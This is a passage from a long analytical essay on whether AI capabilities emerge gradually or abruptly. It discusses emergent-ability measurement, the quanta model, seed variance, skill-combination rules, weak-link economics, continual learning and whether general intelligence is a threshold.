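The choice of measure doesn't explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. It recorded both the number of correct answers and the probability the model gave to the right option, which can rise by any amount, however small. Scores on both measures began to improve only once the model's loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists French-to-English translation and arithmetic with remainders among the tasks that still show breaks.

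The survey also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide what counts as emergent, which divides the total gain by the median gain between one model and the next. If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the total gain is 85 points and the median gain is 10, so the statistic is 8.5. That is below the cut-off, though most people would call the last step a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites Schaeffer's own figure that, even by this standard, 8 per cent of the most jump-prone datasets in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, still counted as emergent.

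The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures, the loss on individual examples, and networks' internal representations. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the mechanism.

### Smooth curves made of small jumps

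If some individual skills do arrive abruptly, the smoothness of the total loss needs an explanation. Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out a small algorithm, such as continuing a numbered list. Their model makes three assumptions:

1. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which ones it has.
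2. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and bigger networks get further down the list.
3. The frequency with which predictions need each quantum follows a power law. If p_k is the share of predictions that need the kth quantum, then p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)).

Suppose that each prediction needs just one quantum, and that the loss on it is b before the network learns that quantum and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta still pays the extra b − a whenever a prediction needs a later one. Adding up these cases gives

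L_n − L∞ = (b − a) Σ_{k>n} p_k ∝ n^(−α)

The last step approximates the sum by an integral. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the formula becomes the scaling law for model size. So a learner can acquire each of its skills in a jump and still have a smooth loss curve.

The jumps shrink quickly. If α is 0.083, the value from Pythia, the first quantum would matter for about 8 per cent of predictions and the thousandth for about one in 22,000.

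Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some far more common than others, following a power law. Each input was a string of 100 ones and zeros with a label for the subtask. The network had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even, and had to learn which three positions each subtask used. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the total loss fell smoothly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 64 subtasks, in which the total loss fell over a period 22.6 times as long as the drop on the median subtask.

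A skill can appear abruptly even if it has no indivisible part. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) represent a network's strength in a skill as a product, ab, with one factor for each of two layers. Each factor grows at a rate proportional to the size of the other. At first both are tiny, so both grow very slowly. As they get larger, they speed each other up, and the product follows an S-shaped curve up to its target. The team adjusted one number to fit how a real two-layer network learned its first skill, and the model then predicted when the network would learn the next four. As Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, a model with a single layer has no such feedback, so it improves fastest at the start and then slows down, with no delay or sudden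 rise.

The evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared how well Pythia models of different sizes predicted individual words. On some words the loss fell at one particular size, but on most it fell at several. This could mean that most predictions draw on many quanta, or that language models don't learn in discrete pieces at all. They also tried to find quanta directly by grouping 10,000 predictions according to which parameters they depended on. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, but the method was uncertain by at least 0.2. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and conceded that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

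Others have since tested and used the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that it predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a joint law for model size and data, based on the argument that both limit the number of skills a model can learn. A bigger model helps less when training text is scarce, because repeating the same text doesn't supply new rare skills.

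In the original version of the theory, networks always learn the most widely used skills first, so no skill learned late can change the total loss by much. In Minniti and colleagues' version, the time a network takes to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that need the skill and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. A skill that almost every task needs could then be learned late if it were hard enough, and its effect would be noticeable. Something like this happens on a small scale within training runs. Induction heads, the circuits that continue a phrase from earlier in the text, form abruptly and immediately improve a model's use of context. But the loss curves have stayed smooth across models of increasing size.

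Even a tiny drop in loss could matter a great deal to people, because loss weights each skill by how often it helps to predict text. Predicting text from the internet rarely requires finding a new proof or a flaw in a widely used program, so a model could gain such a skill with no visible change in its loss. The quanta model therefore explains why average prediction improves smoothly, but it does not guarantee smooth outcomes.

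### Identical models that succeed or fail

Most graphs of emergent abilities plot a single training run at each model size, because large runs are expensive. Each run starts with random parameter values, which are set by a number called the seed, and the choice of seed affects the results. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on addition with 200 seeds at each size, and on a counting task with 250. Models of the same size had the same architecture and training settings. The researchers tested whether the models could go beyond their training, for example by adding 40-digit numbers after practising on numbers of up to 35 digits.

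At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had mastered the longer problems and one that failed on nearly all of them, with few in between. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs that succeeded mostly rose gradually. The researchers set the threshold for success at 20 per cent accuracy.

This explains how a smooth trend can look like a jump. Suppose the chance of success rises from 10 to 90 per cent over nine model sizes. A laboratory that trains one model at each size will probably see a few failures and then an abrupt success, and may conclude that it has found the critical size. If it trained a hundred models at each size, it would see a gradual rise. On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues picked out one seed whose scores jumped with size and another whose scores rose in almost a straight line. Both had the same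 architecture, so architecture can't explain the difference.

The two groups also appeared in a continuous measure, the loss on the worst digit of each answer, so strict scoring didn't cause the split. There was one real threshold, at three layers. No model with fewer layers succeeded, whatever its seed, and the successful group appeared all at once when the networks reached three. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that minimum, so someone looking at single runs would have badly overestimated how large a network had to be.

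Retraining a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the team took two small versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained the models further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With the smaller model, which has 0.5 billion parameters:

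- When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, nearly every run scored close to zero, because the models didn't produce a valid multiple-choice answer.
- At 10 per cent, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25 per cent, the score for guessing among four options.
- Above 20 per cent, all 80 runs were around or above that level.

The model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded in every run with the 10 per cent mixture. The loss on the exam questions also split into separate groups, whereas the ordinary training loss had a distribution with a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds. This experiment is mostly about learning the format of an exam, so it reveals little about how models acquire knowledge or reasoning. But it shows how lacking a small skill can lower a model's score on everything else it knows.

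In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from training sentences that fit two different rules. The correct rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the wrong one is to move whichever auxiliary comes first. Networks with three layers applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70 per cent. The added capacity of six layers made networks more consistent, but not always correct. Most scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

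Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size and saved copies from throughout training. One task was to repeat a sequence, so that after seeing "1 … 9 1 … 8" the model should predict 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, but some smaller models never did. In the models that succeeded, the probability given to the right answer stayed close to zero for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The timing of the jump varied from seed to seed, but it came earlier on average in larger models.

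The researchers traced these moments to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a transformer draws on when it processes a new one. A transformer has many attention heads working in parallel. Just before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Just after it, they concentrated on a few useful places, such as the previous word or the word to copy. To test whether this change caused the jump, the team took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy of the model saved after the jump and imposed them on the copy saved before it. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one could. Its other parts were already good enough, and its attention patterns had limited its performance.

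Such patterns are hard to find when only a few places in a long text matter. On an artificial task in which each output depended on 3 of 16 inputs, small transformers went through long plateaus and sudden drops in loss, and runs with different random seeds learned the parts of the task in different orders. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the attention towards the right inputs, the same networks learned the task smoothly and almost at once. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that combines inputs without attention, was about ten times better than a transformer at learning the pattern, though the team saw this on only one artificial task. Both kinds of network are general learners, so how abruptly a skill appears may depend less on whether the architecture is unified than on how easily it finds the pattern the skill needs.

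## A bundle of skills: gradual growth and the last missing part

Hanson expected a mind made of many separate tools to improve gradually, because a better version of one tool adds little to the whole. That follows if the tools' contributions simply add together. But many jobs fail if any one part fails. A surgeon with steady hands and a perfect memory for anatomy still can't operate safely if she can't tell when a patient is bleeding. A bundle of skills can therefore improve smoothly or abruptly, depending on how the skills combine.

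### Four ways to combine skills

Give each skill a score between 0 and 1, the probability that the system does that part of the work correctly. Four simple rules turn these scores into a score for the whole:

- Under the sum rule, each skill is worth something by itself, like the apps on a phone. The whole is the total of the parts or, on the same 0-to-1 scale, their average.
- Under the product rule, a task needs every skill, and the skills fail independently, so the scores multiply as they did in the task with fifty steps.
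- Under the minimum rule, the weakest skill sets the level, as the slowest machine does on an assembly line.
- Under the maximum rule, the skills are alternative ways to do the same task, and the system uses the best one.

The table shows a system with ten skills, nine of which score 0.95, before and after the tenth goes from 0.05 to 0.95.

| Rule | Tenth skill at 0.05 | Tenth skill at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
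| Sum (as an average) | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In every row, the system is a bundle of skills, and the same skill improves by the same amount. Someone tracking the average would see a good system get slightly better, while someone who needed whole tasks done would see a useless system start to succeed more often than not.

The sum rule dilutes even a very abrupt improvement in one skill, and dilutes it more as the number of skills grows. This is why the quanta model can produce a smooth loss curve from small jumps. The product and minimum rules describe complementary skills, which are worth much more together than apart.

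The big gain in the middle rows requires the tenth skill to be the only one missing. If another skill had been stuck at 0.30, fixing the tenth would have raised the whole to only 0.30 under the minimum rule and 0.19 under the product rule. Observers often know that a system lacks something without knowing how many things it lacks, so they may expect a leap from a discovery that fixes one skill while another still limits the system.

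### How suddenly the last skill arrives

If the other skills stay fixed, the product rule gives a jump in success only when the last skill itself jumps. With nine skills at 0.95, the chance of success is 0.95⁹ × s, or about 0.63s, where s is the score of the tenth skill, so success rises in a straight line with s. If s climbs from 0.05 to 0.95 in equal steps over five years, success goes from 3 to 14, 26, 37, 49 and finally 60 per cent, a gain of about 11 percentage points every year. Progress is faster than it was while s was flat, but it is spread evenly over the five years.

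Success rises more steeply when all ten skills improve together. The success rate is then s¹⁰, which is 0.1 per cent when every skill is at 0.5, 35 per cent at 0.9 and 90 per cent at 0.99. If each skill starts at 0.5 and gains 0.04 a year, success is still below 3 per cent after five years, but reaches 35 per cent after ten and 82 per cent after twelve.

Even so, success never rises more than ten times as fast as the skills do, because the curve's slope is 10s⁹. With n skills, the limit is n times. Multiplication can therefore turn slow progress into fast progress, but it can't produce a true jump in success unless at least one of the skills jumps.

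Developers also have a strong reason to work on whatever is missing. In the lopsided system, adding 0.01 to the tenth skill raises success by 0.63 percentage points, while adding 0.01 to one of the other nine raises it by only 0.03. AI Impacts makes a similar economic argument. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets flew at just over 500 metres a second, manufacturers whose guns reached only 100 would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. Buyers would then get a much better weapon at a much higher price, so speed might jump, but value for money would not. AI Impacts doesn't know how well the historical record supports this theory, but nuclear weapons seem to fit it, because they were a leap in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in destruction per dollar.

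This argument assumes that people know what is missing and that money helps them get it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes a case in which neither is true. If programmers lack one key insight for a long time while they solve everything else, AI may go from below human level to far above it when the insight comes, without stopping at the levels in between. In the ten-skill example, the other nine skills would have reached 0.99 or better by then. A contributor to *Superintelligence 6*, the notes and comments of an online reading group on the book, replied that this is conceivable but seems to happen rarely on a large scale. The contributor added that the argument is not specific to intelligence, since one could make it about any project.

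### A general reasoner behind specialised tools

The maximum rule can also hide progress for a long time. Bostrom imagines an AI made of two subsystems, one with specialised techniques for particular kinds of problem and one that reasons about anything. At first the general reasoner's solutions are always worse than the specialised ones, so it contributes nothing to overall performance. It then improves quickly with a small, constant effort from its developers. Tests of the whole system show no change until the general reasoner overtakes the specialised techniques. From then on, the whole system improves as quickly as the reasoner does.

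For example, suppose the specialised techniques start with a score of 54 and gain 1 point a year, while the general reasoner starts at 0 and gains 10 a year.

| Year | Specialised techniques | General reasoner | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| 3 | 57 | 30 | 57 |
| 5 | 59 | 50 | 59 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 7 | 61 | 70 | 70 |
| 8 | 62 | 80 | 80 |

In year 6 the growth rate jumps from 1 point a year to 10, but the level does not jump, because the two subsystems are equal when one takes over from the other. An annual test in year 7 would still show a 10-point gain, which would have taken ten years at the earlier rate.

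Bostrom uses the example to show that AI may suddenly become easier to improve. He defines the rate of change in intelligence as optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving a system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to that effort). In his example, effort stays constant and recalcitrance plummets. But the reading-group contributor pointed out that in a system whose performance is the maximum of two parts, growth has merely switched from following one part to following the other. The general reasoner was as easy to improve in year 2 as in year 7, although improving it didn't affect the total until the crossover. The example is therefore better evidence that outsiders could be surprised than that AI would become easier to improve. Developers who tested the general reasoner separately could have predicted the crossover years ahead.

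The change would be even less surprising if the system does many jobs. Specialised tools differ in quality, so a general reasoner would overtake the weak ones early and the strong ones late. Growth in average performance would then speed up gradually, with hundreds of small bends in the curve instead of one. The level of performance would jump only if the developers kept the general reasoner switched off until it was far ahead of the tools it replaced.

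### Weak links in the economy

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, making a product takes many tasks, and the product's value depends on the quality of all of them multiplied together. Firms that already have skilled workers therefore gain the most from hiring another. By the same logic, the last missing skill is worth most to a system that already has all the others.

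Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a related idea to AI. In their model of the economy, output Y depends on the amounts Yᵢ of many different tasks. With a finite number of tasks, and weights αᵢ that add up to 1, it takes the form

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. This formula covers three of the four rules. Y approaches a weighted sum as σ grows large, becomes a weighted product at σ = 1, and approaches the minimum as σ approaches 0. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes every task essential. Even an infinite amount of some tasks gives a finite total, because the scarce tasks, which they call weak links, limit it.

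The effect is easiest to see when σ is one half, because the formula then reduces to 1/Y = Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ. Start with every task at 1, so that Y is 1 as well. If machines then supply unlimited amounts of tasks with a combined weight of β, and nothing else changes, output becomes 1/(1 − β):

| Weight of the tasks that machines supply without limit | Output |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
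| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | no limit |

Output would be higher than this if workers moved from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, but the pattern would be the same. Automating the first half of the tasks would double output, and most of the gain would come from automating the last few.

Within each task, Jones and Tonetti use something close to the maximum rule, since people and machines are alternatives and firms pick the cheaper one. When machines improve continuously, a firm switches when the two cost the same, so productivity doesn't jump at the switch but gains afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. As in Bostrom's crossover, the curve bends but has no step. The effect over decades is still very large. For American private business, they estimate that growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) between 1950 and 2023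 would have been 87 per cent lower if firms had never automated any tasks beyond those that machines already did in 1950.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth in a version of the model where automation helps produce ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of the private economy, growth speeds up for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and income becomes infinite in about 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. These numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to reconstruct which tasks firms automated and when, a step they themselves call "heroic".

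Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and the much larger ones of AI companies to these weak links. The simulations base their pace of automation on decades when machines took over tasks a few at a time. If the tasks that people still do are hard for many unrelated reasons, machines will probably take them over one after another. If they are all hard for the same reason, such as a missing general ability, one discovery could let machines take them all over at once, much as if they were a single task, and the pace of past automation would be a poor guide.

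Weak links may also delay the benefits of AI more than the dangers. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that breaking one link can be enough to ruin a whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to total output, because people would still do most other tasks at their usual speed. But a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An attacker can choose a task that suits the AI's best skill and target the weakest point in the victim's security, so an AI with uneven skills could become dangerous long before it was a competent worker.

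### People as the missing part

One argument for sudden jumps, which AI Impacts calls "uneven skills", pictures an AI working alone. To replace a person at a task, a machine needs at least a minimal level of every skill the task requires. By the time its weakest skill is good enough, some of its others will probably be far better than a human's. For instance, self-driving cars that are safe enough to be allowed on the roads in all conditions might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could become much safer as soon as these cars were common. Likewise, the first AI that could replace people at most jobs would be superhuman at many parts of them, and society would gain all of those abilities at once.

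AI Impacts replies that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, which is common, whereas large discontinuities are rare. It also argues that a machine seldom has to replace a person all at once. Computers were good at finding routes long before they could steer, and drivers used them for directions, so self-driving cars will not bring a sudden jump in navigation.

The ten-skill system succeeds 3 per cent of the time on its own. If a person does the tenth part with a score of 0.95, the success rate rises to 60 per cent. The system will reach the same rate alone once it acquires that skill. Its success rate without help will then jump from 3 to 60 per cent, but customers who already had a person doing the tenth part will notice no difference in the work. A measure of what AI can do without help can therefore jump while a measure of what people get done with AI stays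 flat.

The reply is weaker for the quantity of work than for its quality. If the ten parts of a job take equally long, a person who does only the tenth part can contribute to ten jobs in the time one used to take. If the person's part shrinks to a hundredth of the work, they can contribute to a hundred. Once the person's part disappears, people's time no longer limits output, and the number of jobs depends on how many copies of the system the available computers can run. Output would barely change if few computers were available, but with a great many it could soar within days, even though each job was done no better than before.

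Some of a machine's strengths also can't be combined with a person's skills. AI Impacts gives the example of a computer that reacts very fast but can't drive safely. If a human did the steering, the human would slow everything down. The same problem arises in any work where steps follow each other quickly and a person would have to approve each one. In such work the uneven-skills argument still largely holds, and the machine's speed may start to matter all at once, when it no longer needs help.

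### How language and image models combine skills

The rules so far are assumptions about how skills combine. Researchers have also tested what trained networks do when a task needs several skills at once.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied a small image generator. Each picture showed an object that was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. Of the eight possible combinations, the training pictures included only the large red circle and the three objects that differed from it in a single property. To draw a small blue triangle, the network had to combine three changes that it had only seen separately.

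The network first learned to reproduce the kinds of object in its training pictures. It then learned to draw kinds that differed from all of these in one property, and finally the kind that differed in two. The ability to draw new combinations appeared suddenly. Okawa and colleagues explain this by the product rule, under which progress on each property multiplies the effect of progress on the others. Combinations with a property that was rare in the training pictures took much longer to learn.

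The multiplication is partly built into the scoring, because Okawa and colleagues estimated the probability that each property was right and multiplied the three together. This is reasonable, since a small red triangle is the wrong answer to a request for a small blue one. But it makes the experiment better evidence of when the separate abilities develop than of whether they multiply. Three factors also can't produce a very steep curve, since the product rises at most three times as fast as its parts. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models.

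In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) proved a theorem about how fast language models should improve at combinations of skills. They treat language as a huge collection of short texts, each requiring k skills drawn at random from a long list. Understanding one sentence might require knowledge of pronouns, cause and effect, and how city councils work. They define a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on questions about texts that require that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills as its success rate on questions about texts that require both.

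Scaling laws supply the rest. The part of the loss that a better model could still remove, L − L∞ in the notation of the scaling law, roughly halves when developers make both the model and its training data ten times larger. Arora and Goyal assume that the model's mistakes on the questions fall in proportion. The main step of the proof is short:

1. Join the texts at random in twos, and count a double text as wrong if the model makes a mistake on either half.
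2. After the tenfold scale-up, the model errs on half as many single texts as before, so the share of double texts it gets wrong is at most the old share of single texts.
3. Each double text needs 2k random skills, which is the same as k random pairs of skills.
4. Pairs of skills are now related to double texts exactly as single skills used to be related to single texts, so the same calculation guarantees the same competence.

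If a model is reasonably good at single skills, a model ten times larger will be about as good at pairs of skills, and one a hundred times larger will be about as good at sets of four. These are lower bounds, so real models may do better. The result also implies that models can combine skills in ways they have never seen. With 10,000 skills there are about 400 trillion possible sets of four, far too many for a training corpus to contain.

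The theorem suggests that complex abilities arrive steadily, with the number of skills a model can combine doubling at each tenfold increase in scale. Arora and Goyal think "slow emergence" is a better name for what happens on most tasks. However, they assume that test texts resemble training texts and that each text's skills are a random draw. The theorem offers no guarantee about tasks that need a skill that hardly ever appears in text, or one that the model can't learn by predicting words, and these are the missing skills that would matter most.

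Different assumptions lead to a threshold. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) assumes that a model can combine two skills directly if they occur together often enough in its training data. It also assumes that a model that can combine A with B and B with C can combine A with C. As training data grows, more pairs of skills become linked, and past a certain point most skills suddenly belong to one connected network.

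A standard result about random networks shows how sharp this change is. If each skill has c links on average, the share S of skills in the largest connected group satisfies S = 1 − e^(−cS). This share is practically zero until c reaches 1, then rises to 18 per cent at c = 1.1, 58 per cent at 1.5 and 80 per cent at 2. The ability to combine skills therefore starts to grow at a definite point and grows very fast, but it rises continuously from zero. Nayak and Varshney add that more advanced skills have later thresholds, so performance on a task that needs several levels of skill rises, levels off and rises again, and a plateau may only mean that the next threshold has not been reached.

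In actual training runs, skills appear in a fairly regular order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked models from four families during training, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task.

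In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than the simple tasks it was made from. In 19 cases it emerged before one of its parts, and in 3 cases, all of which involved picking out the first letter of a word, it emerged before both. Tasks also emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, although agreement was much weaker when Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best score.

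The simple skill of spelling a word backwards was much like the missing tenth part. Scores on composite tasks that required it, such as translating the Spanish "hola" into English and reversing the answer to get "olleh", mostly stayed at zero throughout training. The models learned to translate, but that did not help when a task also required reversal.

The 22 exceptions show that the product rule is only an approximation. A network that passes a composite test before the tests of its parts may have learned the combination as a single skill, or the parts may be harder in isolation. Progress on the parts also doesn't fully determine when a network learns the composite task. Liu and colleagues could predict progress on a composite task quite well from other tasks that the model represented internally in a similar way. When they used only simple tasks as predictors, the average error grew by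 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1, so learning to combine skills seems to be partly a separate skill.

All of these tasks are tiny compared with a job, and the models tested were small by 2026 standards. But the regular order makes it less likely that new abilities will come as a surprise. If composite abilities usually appear after their parts, developers can track the parts and see which one is limiting the rest.

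### Learning on the job

The most discussed candidate for a last missing part of today's AI is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training has finished. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once its developer releases it. The model can use the text in its current session, but if a new session starts without that text, the model keeps nothing it learned from it. Without continual learning, a model starts each day like a new employee, whereas a human employee remembers the mistakes of the first week and after six months knows the firm's customers, its unwritten rules and the faults of its old software.

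Continual learning would be an unusually important missing part because almost every job needs it. It could also fill other gaps, because a system that learns on the job can acquire skills its developers never thought to train. It therefore looks like the general mechanism in the argument for a jump, added to a system that already has most of the other skills.

Yet continual learning already exists in a weak form. Agents can keep written notes and consult them later. Google's ReasoningBank (2025) stores lessons from an agent's successes and failures and retrieves the relevant ones for new tasks. In SEAL, a 2025 method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a model writes its own training examples and updates its parameters with them, though it tends to forget some of what it learned before. Each of these approaches provides a limited form of continual learning, which suggests that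 the skill comes in degrees. By the product rule, if it improves steadily, so will performance on the jobs that depend on it.

People also supply much of this skill already. When a model is weak in some field, its developer can collect examples, design exercises and train it further. Companies used this approach to bring models to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. A system that did all of this for itself would be much more autonomous, but not immediately much more capable in fields where developers had already done the work. The largest gains would come in the many small niches, such as the habits of a single office, where nobody finds it worth paying engineers to retrain a model.

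How abrupt the effect would be depends on the time between a version that is good enough to be useful and one that learns as well as a person. Some AI safety researchers expect useful but limited versions to come first and give some warning, but think the gap might be only a few months. If the gap were several years, firms would hand over their work gradually as the systems learned more reliably, but if it were a few months, the tenth factor would go from low to high almost at once in a great many jobs.

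## Whether general intelligence is all-or-nothing

Continual learning seems to come in degrees, but some researchers think that general intelligence does not. Thane Ruthenis, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), argued in 2023 that a system either is generally intelligent or isn't. If he is right, premise 2 is true, and a general algorithm with a part missing hardly works at all.

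### The analogy with Turing-completeness

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. With the right table, it can carry out any calculation that any computer can. A system is Turing-complete if it can imitate every such machine.

A finite-state machine is less capable than a Turing-complete system because its only memory is a fixed number of internal states. With ten states, it can't check that a text closes every bracket it opens if the brackets nest more than ten deep, because it has too few states to keep count. Adding states would raise this limit, but a Turing-complete system doesn't have one.

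Ruthenis's argument has five steps:

1. Some important abilities are binary. A system is Turing-complete or it isn't, and a Turing-complete system can do things that one just short of it never could.
2. Some abilities can take only one form. A few simple requirements for consistent reasoning are enough to fix the rules of probability, so anything that reasons well about uncertainty has to follow them.
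3. Human thought is universal in a similar way. People can form an idea of anything that mathematics can describe, and can group many ideas into one. A chess player thinks of a long series of moves as a strategy, and an economist thinks of a mass of traders as a market. Some things are too complicated to hold in one's head, but pen and paper help, so the limits concern quantity and not kind.
4. Any mind in a world larger than itself needs this ability. It has to summarise the world, and it can't know in advance whether the next thing to summarise will behave like a cell, an electron or a government.
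5. General intelligence is therefore one specific thing, a planning algorithm that can use any concept the mind invents. A system has this algorithm or lacks it.

For example, a person who hears the rules of a new board game can work out a decent strategy before playing it. Ruthenis thinks other animals learn a concept and its use together, as when they taste a new fruit and find it good or bad. An animal that could invent abstract concepts would gain nothing from them unless it could also plan with them, and planning without new concepts would be little better than trial and error.

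If no such threshold existed, Ruthenis would expect octopuses to succeed by methods humans could never understand, and much of nature to be permanently beyond us. One critic replied that nature did begin as a mystery to humans, as it was to other species, and that people came to understand it gradually, through much accumulated work.

Even Ruthenis does not expect ability to jump at the moment the algorithm appears. The first system to have it might give it little computing power and rely mostly on older habits. Humans, for example, hunted and gathered for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. Capability would jump after this threshold, once the system had the resources to use the algorithm (see premise 4). Ruthenis expects this delay to be short for AI because developers already give their systems so much computing power.

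### A low bar

Very simple systems can be Turing-complete. Examples include a computer with only one type of instruction and Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. If general intelligence is also a threshold that simple systems can cross, AI may have crossed it long ago, perhaps with the neural networks of the 1990s, and all progress since then may have been gradual.

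Ruthenis answers that a Turing-complete component is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. The system also needs a critical mass of concepts and rules of thumb for the planner to work on. If such a component were enough, Ruthenis argues, the hand-written AI programs of the last century would have succeeded.

This is a reasonable answer, but it weakens the analogy, because a computer doesn't need a large amount of knowledge to become Turing-complete. If general intelligence does require that much knowledge, then Hanson was right that content matters a great deal, and a system may approach the threshold slowly and measurably.

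### Universal planners

Computer scientists already have a mathematical description of a fully general planner. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents AIXI as a model of a superintelligent agent. It works roughly as follows:

- AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far.
- It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore counts 1,024 times as much.
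- It uses the weighted programs to predict the results of its possible actions, and chooses the action that leads to the highest expected reward.

AIXI can learn to act in any world that a program can describe, but no real computer can run it, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. Researchers have built scaled-down versions, but one of Ruthenis's critics pointed out that these, and other systems that combine computers with general planning methods, have improved results much less than other changes to AI systems have. The critic concluded that progress comes mainly from accumulating those other changes.

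Ruthenis replied that general intelligence is the algorithm for finding the other changes systematically. The critic agreed that widely applicable methods exist, such as trial and error or the scientific method, but thought they achieve little until people have used them to build up specific knowledge.

AIXI is good evidence that universality alone is of little use. It is weaker evidence against Ruthenis, who means a planner that is both universal and efficient. But efficiency comes in degrees. Two programs can solve the same set of problems, one in an hour and the other in a thousand years, and other programs could take any amount of time in between.

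Other critics doubt that any intelligence is really general. The AI researcher François Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, answers that most of these problems belong to worlds where, unlike in ours, the past has no describable relation to the future. People can function on the Moon, though their ancestors never went there, because it is enough like the Earth for learning from experience to work there too. So intelligence can be general in the sense of coping with any regular world. This defence is convincing, though minds may still differ in how many kinds of regularity they can pick up.

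### Limited memory and time

A true Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, which brains and computers lack, so several critics thought that general intelligence must be a matter of degree. One saw weaker forms of abstract thought in other mammals, and noted that writing and new concepts have let people think about things their ancestors couldn't. When this critic tried to treat general intelligence as binary, either humans lacked it or most animals and language models had it.

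Ruthenis answers that minds can have the same algorithm and still differ in memory, speed and how much control the algorithm has over the rest of the mind. Learning to add on paper is similar. A child who has only memorised sums up to ten plus ten cannot work out 347 + 285. Once she learns to add column by column and carry, she has crossed a threshold, because she can in principle add numbers of any length. But if she gets each column right 90 per cent of the time, she will get 73 per cent of three-column sums right and only 35 per cent of ten-column sums. If practice raises her accuracy to 99 per cent per column, she will get 90 per cent of the ten-column sums right.

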